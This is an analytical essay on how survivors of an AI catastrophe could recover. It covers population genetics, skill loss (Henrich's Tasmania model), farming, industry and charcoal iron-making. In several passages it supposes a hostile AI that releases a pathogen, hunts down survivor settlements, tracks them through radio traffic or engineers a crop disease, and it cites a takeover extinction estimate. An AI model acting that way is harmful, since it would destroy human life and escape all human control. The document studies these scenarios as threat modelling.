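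Australia and New Zealand would do better if they kept trading with each other. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of which crops New Zealand should grow in a nuclear winter, assumes as a worst case that even trade with Australia would stop. If a few ships could still cross the Tasman Sea, Australian steel and fuel could keep New Zealand's farm machinery running, and New Zealand could send food to Australia in a bad drought. The New Zealand government made such trade slightly easier in 2026 by aligning its fuel specifications with Australia's.

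Island nations could also feed some people abroad. Boyd and colleagues calculate that New Zealand's existing farmland could in theory support 43.2 million people if farmers switched to wheat, potatoes and milk and had enough fuel. In a severe nuclear winter it could support 16.8 million, which leaves food for nearly 12 million people abroad, but billions would still be short of food. Boyd and colleagues also warn that exporting countries might grow less to save diesel, which would worsen hunger in countries that rely on imports.

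Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving*, discuss islands as places where survivors could regroup after a social collapse. Sending knowledge and skilled people from a working state would take much less fuel than sending grain. The state could broadcast farming and medical advice by radio from the first week. Later it could send seed and nurses, send a few engineers to restart a dam in Chile or South Africa, and bring people back to train.

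Help that the island sent abroad would achieve most in the first year or two, while skilled people there were still alive and their machines had not yet rusted. But the island would also have the least fuel to spare then. If the AI had released a pathogen, any returning ship could bring it back, so the crew might have to spend weeks in quarantine offshore before landing.

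## How many people are needed to keep a population and its skills

New Zealand's five million people would be enough to avoid inbreeding. But the coast of Chile might have scattered settlements of 40 or 300 people, each growing or catching its own food and seldom meeting the others. Some could die out within a few generations even if they had enough to eat. Others might survive but lose many of their founders' skills.

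### Inbreeding and bad luck

In a small, isolated group, everyone soon becomes related. Geneticists describe how fast this happens with the effective population size, Ne. An idealised population of Ne people, all equally likely to become parents, would become inbred as fast as the real one.

Ne is usually smaller than the number of adults, N. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, explains that this is mainly because some adults leave many offspring and others leave none. If φ is the variance in the number of offspring divided by the mean, then in a population of steady size

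Ne/N ≈ 2/(1 + φ).

If chance alone determines who has children, φ is about 1 and Ne is about equal to N. If φ is 4, Ne is 40 per cent of N. An imbalance between the sexes matters less unless it is extreme, as it would be on many submarines. With M men and W women, Ne is 4MW/(M + W). A crew of 150 men and 5 women would have an effective size of about 19, compared with about 155 if the same number of people were evenly split between the sexes.

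After t generations, an isolated population keeps this share of its original genetic variety:

(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

A population with an effective size (Ne) of 50 loses 1 per cent of its remaining genetic diversity in each generation. It keeps 95 per cent after five generations and 67 per cent after 40, which is roughly a thousand years. With an Ne of 500, it would still have 96 per cent after a thousand years.

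Conservationists long treated an effective population size (Ne) of 50 as enough for the short term. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, think this is too low. They calculate that five generations at that size would reduce a wild population's average fitness (its members' success in surviving and breeding) by 26 per cent. They recommend an Ne of at least 100 to keep the loss below 10 per cent. They calculate in theory that this would take 142, but they chose 100 partly because natural selection may remove some of the harmful genes.

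Inbreeding may harm people less than it harms wild animals. The children of first cousins are slightly more inbred than this, and Alan Bittles and Michael Black estimated in 2010 that they die young about 3.5 percentage points more often than other children. The estimate leaves out any effect on fertility, and hunger and untreated disease would probably widen the gap, but 3.5 points is far below 26 per cent.

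Some of the much larger estimates are for a population that can keep adapting to new conditions indefinitely. The usual estimate is an Ne of 500, which Frankham and colleagues raise to 1,000. Rogstad and Pelikan cite the biologist Russell Lande's recommendation of 5,000. The table converts these into numbers of people, using the average ratio of Ne to N that Frankham and colleagues give for wild species, 0.1 to 0.2.

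| Ne | People needed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 to 500 | Limit inbreeding for about five generations (older rule) |
| 100 | 500 to 1,000 | The same, by the stricter rule |
| 500 | 2,500 to 5,000 | Keep the ability to adapt indefinitely (older rule) |
| 1,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 | The same, by the stricter rule |
| 5,000 | 25,000 to 50,000 | Prevent extinction, according to Lande |

The conversion probably overstates the number of people. Waples points out that some of the low ratios for wild species arise because researchers divided one kind of average by another in populations whose size fluctuated. If φ were 2 in a farming village, 150 adults would give an Ne of 100. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012) also dispute that genetics alone can justify a minimum viable population in the thousands.

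Models of births and deaths can also give minimums in the thousands. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a study of 102 vertebrate populations in which the median minimum viable population was 5,816 adults. Very small groups are vulnerable to bad luck. In a settlement with ten children, for example, there is about a 5 per cent chance that no more than two are girls.

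History gives some reason to think a small group could be enough. Hanson bases his reference point of 100 survivors partly on genetic studies suggesting that about 70 people founded the population of Polynesia and about 70 founded that of the Americas. The real groups were probably larger. The Polynesian study used DNA that people inherit only from their mothers, so it could count only women. Successful founders are also a biased sample, because groups of the same size that died out left no descendants to study.

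Rodriguez gives the example of the Ashkenazi Jews, about ten million of whom descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, including Tay-Sachs and cystic fibrosis, but their numbers grew rapidly. She concludes that a population below the genetic minimum would be less healthy, though not doomed. However, the Ashkenazi founders lived among millions of other people with whom they could trade, an advantage that survivors of a collapse might lack.

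Estimates of how many people a multi-generation starship would need vary just as widely. The anthropologist Cameron Smith calculated in 2014 that a voyage of about 150 years should carry 14,000 to 44,000 people. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 could be enough for a voyage of 6,300 years. Smith allowed for at least one severe disaster and wanted the descendants to arrive in good health, whereas Marin and Beluffi assumed that the crew would follow strict rules about who had children and when. Survivors on Earth would probably face disasters too and have no such rules.

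Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. That seems about right for a group that gets through its first few generations and then grows. A single generation of very low numbers does limited genetic damage, since even with an effective population size (Ne) of 10 a population keeps 95 per cent of its genetic variety. The danger comes from staying small, so a group of 100 that hadn't grown after three centuries would be in much more trouble than its founders were.

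### How fast numbers could recover

A population that grows by a fraction r each year takes ln(1,000)/ln(1 + r) years to grow from 1,000 people to a million.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | 1,000 to a million | 1,000 to eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 6,900 years | 15,900 years |
| 1% | 70 years | 690 years | 1,600 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 350 years | 800 years |

The Ashkenazi population must have grown by an average of about 1.3 to 1.7 per cent a year, and the Amazonian peoples described earlier were growing at nearly 4 per cent a year within a decade of contact. People with plenty of land can therefore sustain the growth rate in the bottom row of the table for a while.

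Such growth is hard to sustain for centuries. Hanson estimates that the world's farming population doubled about once every thousand years, slower than even the top row of the table. At that rate, 100 people would take about 26,000 years to reach the population of 2007, longer than the 20,000 he allows. His doubling time is an average that includes every famine and plague. A population that grew by 1 per cent a year but lost half its members once a century would take about 2,300 years to go from 1,000 to a million, compared with 690 without those losses.

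Even at 2 per cent annual growth, the population would take 14 generations to reach a million. By then nobody alive would have met anyone who had met the founders, and most of the machines in the ruins would have rusted away.

### Many groups and a single cause

If there are many separate groups, most of them can fail without ending the species. Rodriguez illustrates this with eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Suppose each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out and their fates are independent. The chance that all of them die out is

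0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45 per cent. With eight groups of a million it would be 92 per cent. Rodriguez doesn't believe that so large a group would be so fragile, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the number of separate chances.

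She acknowledges that assuming the groups' fates are independent is a weakness. A nuclear winter would cool every region to some extent, a drought might ruin all the groups in one area, and survivors everywhere might be too shocked or distrustful to cooperate. But differences between the groups would make their fates less alike, since some would consist mostly of farmers and others of lawyers, and some would happen to have more people immune to a particular disease. Ordinary natural disasters are also too local to threaten everyone. In 1931, the worst year for them in the past century, they killed about 3.5 million people, under 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

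Her calculation can be extended to allow for a common cause. Let p be the chance that any one group dies out for its own reasons, n the number of groups, and c the chance that a single cause destroys them all. The chance of extinction is then

P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

Adding groups makes pⁿ smaller, but it does nothing to c. Since pⁿ can't fall below zero, P can't fall below c. With p at 99 per cent, the formula gives:

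| Number of groups | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44.8% | 45.3% | 50.3% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 10.03% |
| 8,000 | Almost zero | 1.00% | 10.00% |

If c is 1 per cent, going from 800 groups to 8,000 barely reduces the danger, while halving c would nearly halve it.

An AI that hunts for survivors, an "overkill" threat in Beckstead's terms, is the clearest example of such a cause. Nobody has a good estimate of c, but Greenblatt guesses that a successful takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction. Most of that risk comes from things that would affect everyone at once, so the guess gives some idea of how large c could be. For an AI that had broken down, c might be close to zero, and Rodriguez's sum would be a much better guide.

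The formula assumes a perfect search, but a real one might miss a few places. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI searches for survivors, and that it then has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding and destroying any given group. It would destroy all 800 groups about 45 per cent of the time, so the overall risk of losing every group to the search is about 4.5 per cent. With 8,000 groups, it would destroy them all only about once in 3,000 searches. Having more groups would therefore help a great deal, but much less if the AI could search again. The first search would leave about eight of the 8,000 groups, and the second would probably leave none.

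Refuges built to the same design, or listed in the same government database, would also tend to fail together. Survivors would face a trade-off, because contact between settlements lowers p but raises c. A settlement whose people trade, marry and talk by radio with their neighbours has a better chance of lasting, but an epidemic could spread along the same routes, and an AI that found one settlement could follow the traffic to the rest.

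### How a skill can wear away

A population can survive and still lose its skills. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how this could happen without anyone becoming less intelligent or less hard-working.

Suppose N people are learning to make fishing nets, and all of them try to copy the best net-maker they know. Copying is hard, so the typical learner ends up worse than the teacher by an amount a. Learners also vary in skill, by an amount b. Most fall short of the teacher, but a few have a lucky accident or a good idea and end up better. Each new generation copies the best net-maker of the one before.

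With more learners, there is a better chance that at least one of them beats the old master. For the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich uses (the Gumbel distribution), the best of N learners will on average be b(0.577 + ln N) above the typical one. The average change in skill per generation is therefore

−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

The skill holds steady when this is zero. Solving for N gives the critical number of learners:

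N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

For a difficult net with an a of 8 and a b of 1, N* is e^7.423, or about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners the average skill rises by 0.87 in each generation, and with 800 it falls by 0.74. A simple throwing club, with an a of 5, would need only 83 learners, so people could keep improving their clubs while forgetting how to make nets. The critical number rises steeply with difficulty, and a net with an a of 9 would need about 4,550 learners.

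N is the number of people learning the skill from one another, which can be far smaller than the population. In a refuge of 1,000 people, perhaps ten would be learning to work metal. By the same formula, ten learners could sustain a craft only if a was less than about 2.9 times b. This overstates the risk to metalworking, because a full-time smith practises much more than someone who makes one net a year, and practice should reduce a. Nobody has measured a or b for any real craft, though Henrich hoped that experiments would one day do so. The model explains how a settlement of 1,000 people could lose skills, but it can't predict which ones.

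### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit, while the Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich estimates that there were about 800 learners, leaving out children and the old and assuming that men and women learned different crafts.

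The Tasmanians seem to have lost skills they once had. Seven thousand years ago, one site had three stone tools for every bone tool. By 4,000 years ago it had 15 for every bone tool, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by eating fish. In the cold winters, Tasmanians wore a wallaby skin over their shoulders and grease on the rest of their bodies. Meanwhile, their stone tools got slightly better, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

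The cold doesn't explain this, because the peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a harsher climate on much the same kinds of food, yet had sewn clothes, nets, bows and several kinds of barbed spear. Making one of their arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large, and they kept in touch with larger populations to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject almost all of this. They say that bone points are the only tool the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by snapping a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians still made baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces afterwards, all of which were harder to make. Even the evidence that they once caught fish is in doubt, since one archaeologist has suggested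 that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, or only copied what most people did, the effect of population size would disappear. A group that had lost its most gifted net-makers could also compensate by practising more.

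In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people usually learn from their parents first and then copy someone better if they see one. If learners copy the best person only a fraction of the time, the model gives the same critical population size, but the skill changes more slowly. This seems a good answer to the objection about parents. Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian evidence for another paper, though, and say that little in the theory depends on it.

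The Pacific islands are a better test, because there are several of them. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies at about the time of early European contact. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they counted a stick for prying clams off a reef as one part and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Societies with more people, such as Hawaii with 275,000, had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports the same pattern in 40 groups, where differences in population accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of tool parts.

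Large societies also have more specialists, and Vaesen and colleagues object that Kline and Boyd didn't allow for this. A full-time canoe-builder might make better canoes regardless of how many other builders there were. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support Henrich's model, and points out that Inuit groups of a few hundred people in Greenland had complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, and six of them found that population size made no difference.

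Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies counted only the people within each society, even though these societies were in constant contact with their neighbours and the theory is about how many people share information. This objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since any small group with good tools might have learned from its neighbours. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population also has a much smaller effect if a skill's complexity is defined by how much its parts depend on one another.

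Laboratory experiments haven't settled whether larger groups build up more skill. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better connected groups did. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. The planes flew further over the generations only when each person saw one other person's work, possibly because those who saw more had too much to remember.

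The evidence suggests that isolation puts hard-to-copy skills at risk, and that specialisation, practice and contact with neighbours can make up for small numbers. It doesn't support a fixed population size below which a society forgets its crafts.

Survivors of an AI catastrophe would lose skills much faster than the Tasmanians did. Bone tools took several thousand years to disappear, but a settlement with one dentist would lose dentistry if she died before training another. Suppose each expert has a 30 per cent chance of dying before an apprentice is ready. A settlement with ten trades and one expert in each would have a 97 per cent chance of losing at least one trade. With three experts in each, the chance would be about 24 per cent.

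### How many people industry needs

Hanson is surely right that 100 people could not support an industrial society. He points out that modern production needs electricity, water, transport, medicine, sewage and much else at the same time, and that losing any one of them for long enough can make the others fail. A hundred people could not run all these systems, let alone make the parts for them.

He also seems too pessimistic in doubting that 100 people could support a farming society. Several of the isolated Amazonian groups described earlier grew crops with fewer than 120 people. They had inherited their crops and the knowledge of how to grow them, but many survivors would inherit crops too.

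A rough calculation shows why industry needs so many more people. Suppose about 60 per cent of a population can work. If 80 per cent of them farm, as many did in pre-industrial societies, 12 per cent of the population is free for other trades. Fifty trades with five people in each would require 250 specialists, and so a population of about 2,100. Early industry might need about 1,000 trades with 20 people in each. Even if only half the workers farmed, that would require a population of about 67,000.

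The numbers of trades are guesses, and the true figure for industry is probably much higher, because many industrial processes don't work on a small scale. A blast furnace has to run day and night for months, and 67,000 people might not need that much iron. Ore, coal and good farmland are also seldom in the same place, so some of the population would have to build and run railways or ships to connect them.

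Published estimates vary enormously, mostly because they refer to different levels of technology. The engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 settlers who started with advanced equipment could survive on Mars without deliveries from Earth. He compared the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers would have available. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that keeping today's technology going would take at least 100 million people and perhaps a billion. The supply chain for computer chips makes his guess more plausible. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, buys parts and services from about 5,000 suppliers, each of which has suppliers of its own.

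Great Britain had about ten and a half million people in 1801, when its industrial revolution was well under way, but it imported cotton and exported cloth. New Zealand had only about 800,000 people in 1900 and was already building some of its own railway locomotives, though it imported much of the metal. On this evidence, a few hundred thousand people in regular contact with one another might maintain simple steam-age industry if they could salvage metal. A few million, such as the five million in New Zealand today, could probably do so more securely.

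These figures apply only to people who can trade with one another. If a million survivors were split evenly among a thousand isolated valleys, each valley would have no more industry than a thousand people can support.

### What books can and cannot replace

A library could help survivors make up for the loss of experts. It would spare them centuries of wrong theories, and books can last for generations, so their grandchildren may be able to study subjects that the survivors had no time for.

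But much of what skilled people know is *tacit knowledge*, which they learned by practising beside someone who already had it and can't fully put into words. A welder can see from the colour and movement of the molten metal whether a joint will hold. A textbook can describe the colour, but most beginners will still ruin a lot of joints before they recognise it. In Henrich's terms, a good book reduces *a*, but not to zero.

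Even professional scientists can struggle to reproduce a technology from written descriptions alone. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser whose design had been published. He found none that had succeeded using only the published articles. All the successful laboratories had been in contact with people from a laboratory that already had a working laser.

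Experts sometimes rely on details that they don't know are important. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume making a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. The old plant had closed, there were few records of the process, and most of the people who had worked on it had left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the process as well as they could, but the product had faults. The original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and modern cleaning methods were removing it. The first makers hadn't recorded this because they didn't know it mattered. The explorers who copied the Yandruwandha's nardoo cakes without soaking the seed had made a similar mistake.

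Films would help with some of this, since a viewer can watch a potter's hands. A language model stored on a laptop could answer questions that a book's author never thought of, as long as the laptop worked and survivors of an AI catastrophe were willing to trust the model. Neither could physically guide an apprentice's hand to correct the angle of a chisel.

How much a group can recover from books therefore depends on the subject. Arithmetic, hygiene and crop rotation can be learned well from books. Learning to cast an engine block or grind a bearing without a teacher would probably take years of failed attempts, and a small settlement might not have enough spare food or metal to keep trying. Most people who could teach these trades would be dead within 40 or 50 years, so it would make sense to train apprentices first and leave theoretical subjects for later.

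## From subsistence back to industry

Few survivors would have to go back to foraging. Hundreds of millions of people farm mainly by hand today, and most plausible catastrophes would leave some of them alive with seed, animals and fields. The exceptions would be people who had lost all of these, or who were hiding from machines that could detect a field from the air.

In 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez wrote a second study on whether survivors who had lost both farming and industry would ever recover them. She posted it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely than when she wrote it.

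### Farming

The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and within several thousand years foragers had independently taken up farming in the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and a few other places. Rodriguez infers that farming doesn't depend on rare luck. The leading explanation for the timing is that crops needed a warmer and steadier climate, so she expects survivors to recover farming within years wherever the climate allows.

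Jehn is less sure that foragers would take up farming again. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years and went without farming for nearly all of them, so he thinks the chance must be fairly low, unless the climate really had prevented it. He also expects the change to take about 2,000 years, partly because the Near East took roughly that long to go from the first attempts at farming to established agriculture.

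Much of that time went into turning wild plants and animals into crops and livestock. Survivors could skip this if the domesticated kinds were still around. Goats, pigs and cattle do well in the wild, but maize can't scatter its own seed and would soon die out if nobody planted it. A group that had foraged for three generations would have to get maize from neighbours who still grew it, or from a seed vault if anyone knew where one was and the seed was still alive.

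A hostile AI could make this step much harder. Wheat, rice and maize are all grasses, and one reader of Rodriguez's study points out that only the Andean early farming civilization could have arisen without the grass family. An engineered disease of grasses would leave survivors with potatoes, cassava and beans. Lasting heat would be worse. Rodriguez gives it as the main reason for her greater pessimism, though she means ordinary human-caused warming. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

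A society can move beyond subsistence only if its farmers grow more than they eat. Rodriguez thinks that with crop rotation, manure, crushed bones for phosphorus and simple machines such as seed drills, one farm worker could free five people for other work. That looks too high unless the five include children and old people. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, reports that about 40 per cent of England's male workers were in farming in 1800, so each of them freed only one and a half others. On the Continent the share was usually 65 to 80 per cent.

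Farmers with no surplus may also be unable to produce one. Rodriguez describes a trap in which a village grows just enough to live on, so nobody dares to spend part of the harvest on a new method that might fail. Survivors who had read that beans enrich the soil would take a smaller risk by planting them than the first people to try it did.

### Crafts, trade and states

Jehn considers the step from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society the most likely to happen again, because it happened independently in China, Europe and the Americas. To estimate how long it would take, he relies on Wand and Hoyer, who used a large database of past societies to trace complexity in 23 regions. Complexity typically rose along an S-shaped curve, growing for about 2,500 years.

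People in those regions had to invent writing, money, iron-working and government. Survivors would already know about all of these and could scavenge iron from the ruins. They would also know that germs cause disease, the idea Dartnell would most like to tell someone living 2,000 years ago. Boiled water, latrines and soap need no industry, and a solution of sugar and salt can save people from dying of diarrhoea. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that he had made glass from beach sand, chalk or seashells, and soda ash in a weekend. A patient person could grind such glass into a microscope lens and show doubters the germs.

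Survivors would have too few people living close enough together to trade. A few thousand could know exactly how a market town works and still be too few to populate one.

Having examples to copy doesn't always help people recover a technology, either. Rodriguez notes that Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing. She thinks survivors would do better this time because they would have books. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate, and about 80,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

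So 2,500 years is probably far too long an estimate for a large population that can read. It might be about right for a few hundred people with no neighbours, because they would need most of that time to grow in number.

### Industry arose only once

Jebari, the philosopher who designed an underground refuge, argued in a 2019 talk that survivors would probably recover farming but might not recover industry. Many societies developed farming independently, but only one developed industry that way. China and Bengal had most of its commonly cited causes, including capital-intensive manufacturing, and still didn't industrialise. He concluded that industry was more of a "lucky shot" than it seems.

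MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, replies that industry may have spread too fast for any other society to invent it. Separate societies might each have industrialised eventually, but thousands of years apart. Farming spread slowly enough to begin independently in several places, but British machines reached other countries within decades, long before China might have industrialised on its own in, say, 2600.

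The dates fit MichaelA's reply, although MichaelA hadn't checked them. The known origins of farming are spread over more than 5,000 years, while Belgium was building British-style steam engines and ironworks within about 50 years. But the reply shows only that we would see a single case whether industry was likely or not, so it doesn't show that industry would arise again.

The near misses add a little evidence. Rodriguez describes Northern Song China (960 to 1127), which had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machinery, and where harvests grew faster than the population. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the Song dynasty fell. Rome had property rights, long-distance trade and rising coal production. Some historians think either could have industrialised with better luck. Others think industry also needed the resources of a colonial empire, or the institutions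 and habits of mind that Mokyr describes. Rodriguez adopts the most demanding of these views to be cautious, and concedes that nobody can estimate a frequency from one event.

Another forum user, Aidan O'Gara, suggested that industry might be an easier step than farming, since humans went hundreds of thousands of years without farming and then took only about 10,000 to get from farming to industry. MichaelA answered that the number of people alive might matter more than the number of years. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about nine billion people had been born by 8000 BC, and nearly 90 billion more by 1750, so about ten times as many people were born between farming and industry as before farming. If inventions depend on how many people there are to make them, a small population could take a very long time to return to industry.

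But survivors could copy industry instead of inventing it, which weakens Jebari's argument as much as Mokyr's. David Manheim, in the same discussion, argues that they would know progress was possible unless almost all knowledge was destroyed. Whether they could build what they knew about depends largely on fuel.

### Why coal mattered

Wrigley calls pre-industrial economies "organic" because nearly everything people valued came from plants or animals. The amount of land therefore limited how much they could produce. Land could be used to grow grain, raise sheep for wool, or grow firewood, and more of one meant less of the others.

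The Netherlands advanced far within this limit. By the 1670s only about 40 per cent of Dutch workers were in agriculture, a level England reached more than a century later, and by 1700 a third of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people. The Dutch economy then stagnated for a century. England followed the same path but also mined coal on a large scale.

Even with coal, British output per head grew by only about 0.35 per cent a year between 1760 and 1831, according to estimates cited by Wrigley. One of Rodriguez's readers worries that if fuel and minerals were more expensive next time, output might never grow faster than population, and people would stay poor however good their machines were. This is a serious objection because British output grew only slightly faster than population.

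Survivors might not be short of coal. Although most of the easily reached oil is gone, Dartnell says there is plenty of coal near the surface, especially in China and Russia. His essay in Aeon, *Out of the Ashes*, considers rebuilding without fossil fuels, but he told 80,000 Hours that he had imagined their absence for the sake of argument.

Rodriguez cites the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, an open pit that produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Great Britain produced in 1850. According to an extract from Dartnell's essay in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), a year's growth on one hectare of coppice (trees cut back to the stump and left to regrow) is equivalent to 5 to 10 tonnes of coal. At that rate, replacing the mine's output would take 10 to 20 million hectares of coppice, compared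 with Great Britain's total land area of 23 million hectares.

The mine would be of limited use to survivors. It depends on enormous diesel and electric machines, and on railways to take the coal away, and its coal is good for boilers but poor for iron-making. ACOUP's *Iron, How Did They Make It?* (2020) explains that raw coal doesn't burn hot enough to make iron and tends to contain sulphur, which ruins the metal. Ironworkers first have to turn the coal into coke, which is nearly pure carbon, and only some kinds of coal make good coke. Survivors near the right coalfield would have a big advantage, since everyone else would have to trade for coal or make iron with charcoal.

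### How much woodland iron needs

Suppose half a million people in regular contact want 10,000 tonnes of new iron a year. That is 20 kilograms each, a little less than Britain was making per head in 1800. The woodland they need, in hectares, is

A = Q × w / y,

where Q is the iron in tonnes per year, w the cubic metres of wood for each tonne of iron, and y the cubic metres of wood that a hectare grows in a year.

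FAO's *Use of charcoal in blast furnace operations* gives w for three periods. Swedish furnaces used about 18 cubic metres in the late eighteenth century and less than 12 a century later, and furnaces in the mid-twentieth century used only about 5. Straka and Ramer (2010) report an 1878 survey of 50 American furnaces that used four cords of wood per ton. This is very roughly 10 cubic metres, excluding the gaps between the logs, which agrees with the Swedish trend.

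*An Estimation of Charcoal and Forest Surface Area Needs* gives the yield, y, of coppices that supplied ironworks in what is now southern Belgium between 1750 and 1830. A hectare produced 80 to 100 stacked cubic metres every 20 years, or about 3 cubic metres of solid wood a year. At the high end, FAO describes a Brazilian company whose eucalyptus plantations grew about 20 cubic metres per hectare a year.

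| Wood per tonne of iron | Old European coppice | Brazilian eucalyptus |
|---|---|---|
| 18 m³ | 60,000 ha | 9,000 ha |
| 12 m³ | 40,000 ha | 6,000 ha |
| 5 m³ | 16,700 ha | 2,500 ha |

Even in the worst case, iron production would need less land than food or firewood. It would take a square of woodland about 25 kilometres on each side, or about 62,500 hectares. At the yields assumed earlier for grain without fertiliser, half a million people would need about 150,000 hectares to feed themselves. If each of them also burned a cubic metre of wood a year for cooking and warmth, that would take another 167,000 hectares of coppice.

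They would use about 377,000 hectares, a sixtieth of Great Britain. The island could hold 30 million people living this way if every hectare were good land, but much of it is moor and mountain, so the real limit is far lower. Long before the population reached that limit, towns would have used up the woods within easy reach. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, so the first generations would have plenty of wood, but their descendants would face the shortage Britain had in Elizabethan times.

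Britain's iron output eventually outgrew what charcoal could supply. Pacific Standard's *Peak Wood Forges an Industrial Revolution* gives English iron production as 19,000 tons in 1750, 250,000 in 1800 and 2.5 million in 1850. Making those amounts with the old furnaces and coppices would have needed roughly 0.5, 6.5 and 65 per cent of Great Britain's land, respectively. Knowledge Problem's *The Industrial Revolution Required More Energy Resources* says that the mid-nineteenth-century level would have required covering all of Britain in trees.

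Charcoal could have kept the English iron industry going at its 1750 size but couldn't have supplied the railway age. The 1750 figure of half a per cent of the land doesn't suggest that wood was running out, though a particular furnace could still run short of wood nearby. The wife of one of the ironmasters who pioneered coke wrote that without it English iron would have dwindled away as charcoal grew scarce. According to *Production of the Iron Industry*, historians believed this too until M. W. Flinn argued that it was a fallacy.

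### Brazil's charcoal iron

Brazil is the best modern test of making iron with charcoal. Nogueira, Coelho and Uhlig, in *Sustainable charcoal production in Brazil*, put its charcoal iron output at about 10 million tons a year in the mid-2000s, four times Britain's iron output in 1850. The most common charcoal kilns were domes of ordinary brick, much the same as a century before. A team ran six in rotation, filling one and emptying one each day.

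Survivors could smelt iron with charcoal. If each worker made 50 tonnes of charcoal a year, as Nogueira and colleagues assume, producing 10,000 tonnes of iron a year would require about 140 charcoal-makers with efficient furnaces, or about 400 with eighteenth-century ones. FAO describes a works at Wundowie, in Western Australia, that opened in 1948 with a capacity of 10,000 tons a year and was supporting itself financially by 1953.

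In 2005, though, Brazil's industry got about 53 per cent of its charcoal from native forest rather than plantations, and charcoal-making was destroying an estimated 200,000 hectares of forest a year. Some charcoal travelled as far as 1,000 kilometres, which is too far for an ox cart. Nogueira and colleagues also report slavery and child labour at many of the kilns. A poor society that badly needed iron might well destroy its forests and exploit its workers in the same way.

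Charcoal has not replaced coal in Brazil either. *Forging a sustainable future* (Clark and Swalec, 2024) found that charcoal accounted for only about 11 per cent of the country's steel in 2021. The seven largest plants ran mainly on coal, and all the coke came from imported coal. Charcoal's share is small partly because it crumbles under the weight of ore in a very tall furnace. But FAO says charcoal from dense wood works as well as coke in furnaces making up to at least 400 tons a day. Half a million survivors would need less than 30 tons a day.

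### Electricity without an industrial revolution

Survivors might have electric light before they had steam engines. Wind and water mills are medieval technology, and a generator is mostly copper wire and magnets, so someone who knew the principle could combine them. Dartnell imagines a medieval-looking windmill that makes electricity. Rodriguez cites researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would run a good workshop, but the average European uses 40,000 a year, counting energy of every kind.

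Without fossil fuels, heat would be harder to supply than mechanical power. In an essay extracted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell says electric motors could replace steam engines and electric trains could carry people and goods, but making iron, brick, glass and cement requires temperatures for which "there are few good options but to burn stuff". Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but hardly enough for a blast furnace.

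He somewhat overstates this for a society living among ruins. An electric furnace can melt scrap steel with very roughly 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so the windmill could in principle melt 100 tonnes a year. In practice, such furnaces need a lot of power at once, which suits a dam much better than a windmill. Ore is different because the furnace must also remove its oxygen, which is simplest to do with carbon. Survivors might not need ore for a long time. Dartnell points out that even badly rusted girders would be rich ore after a thousand years.

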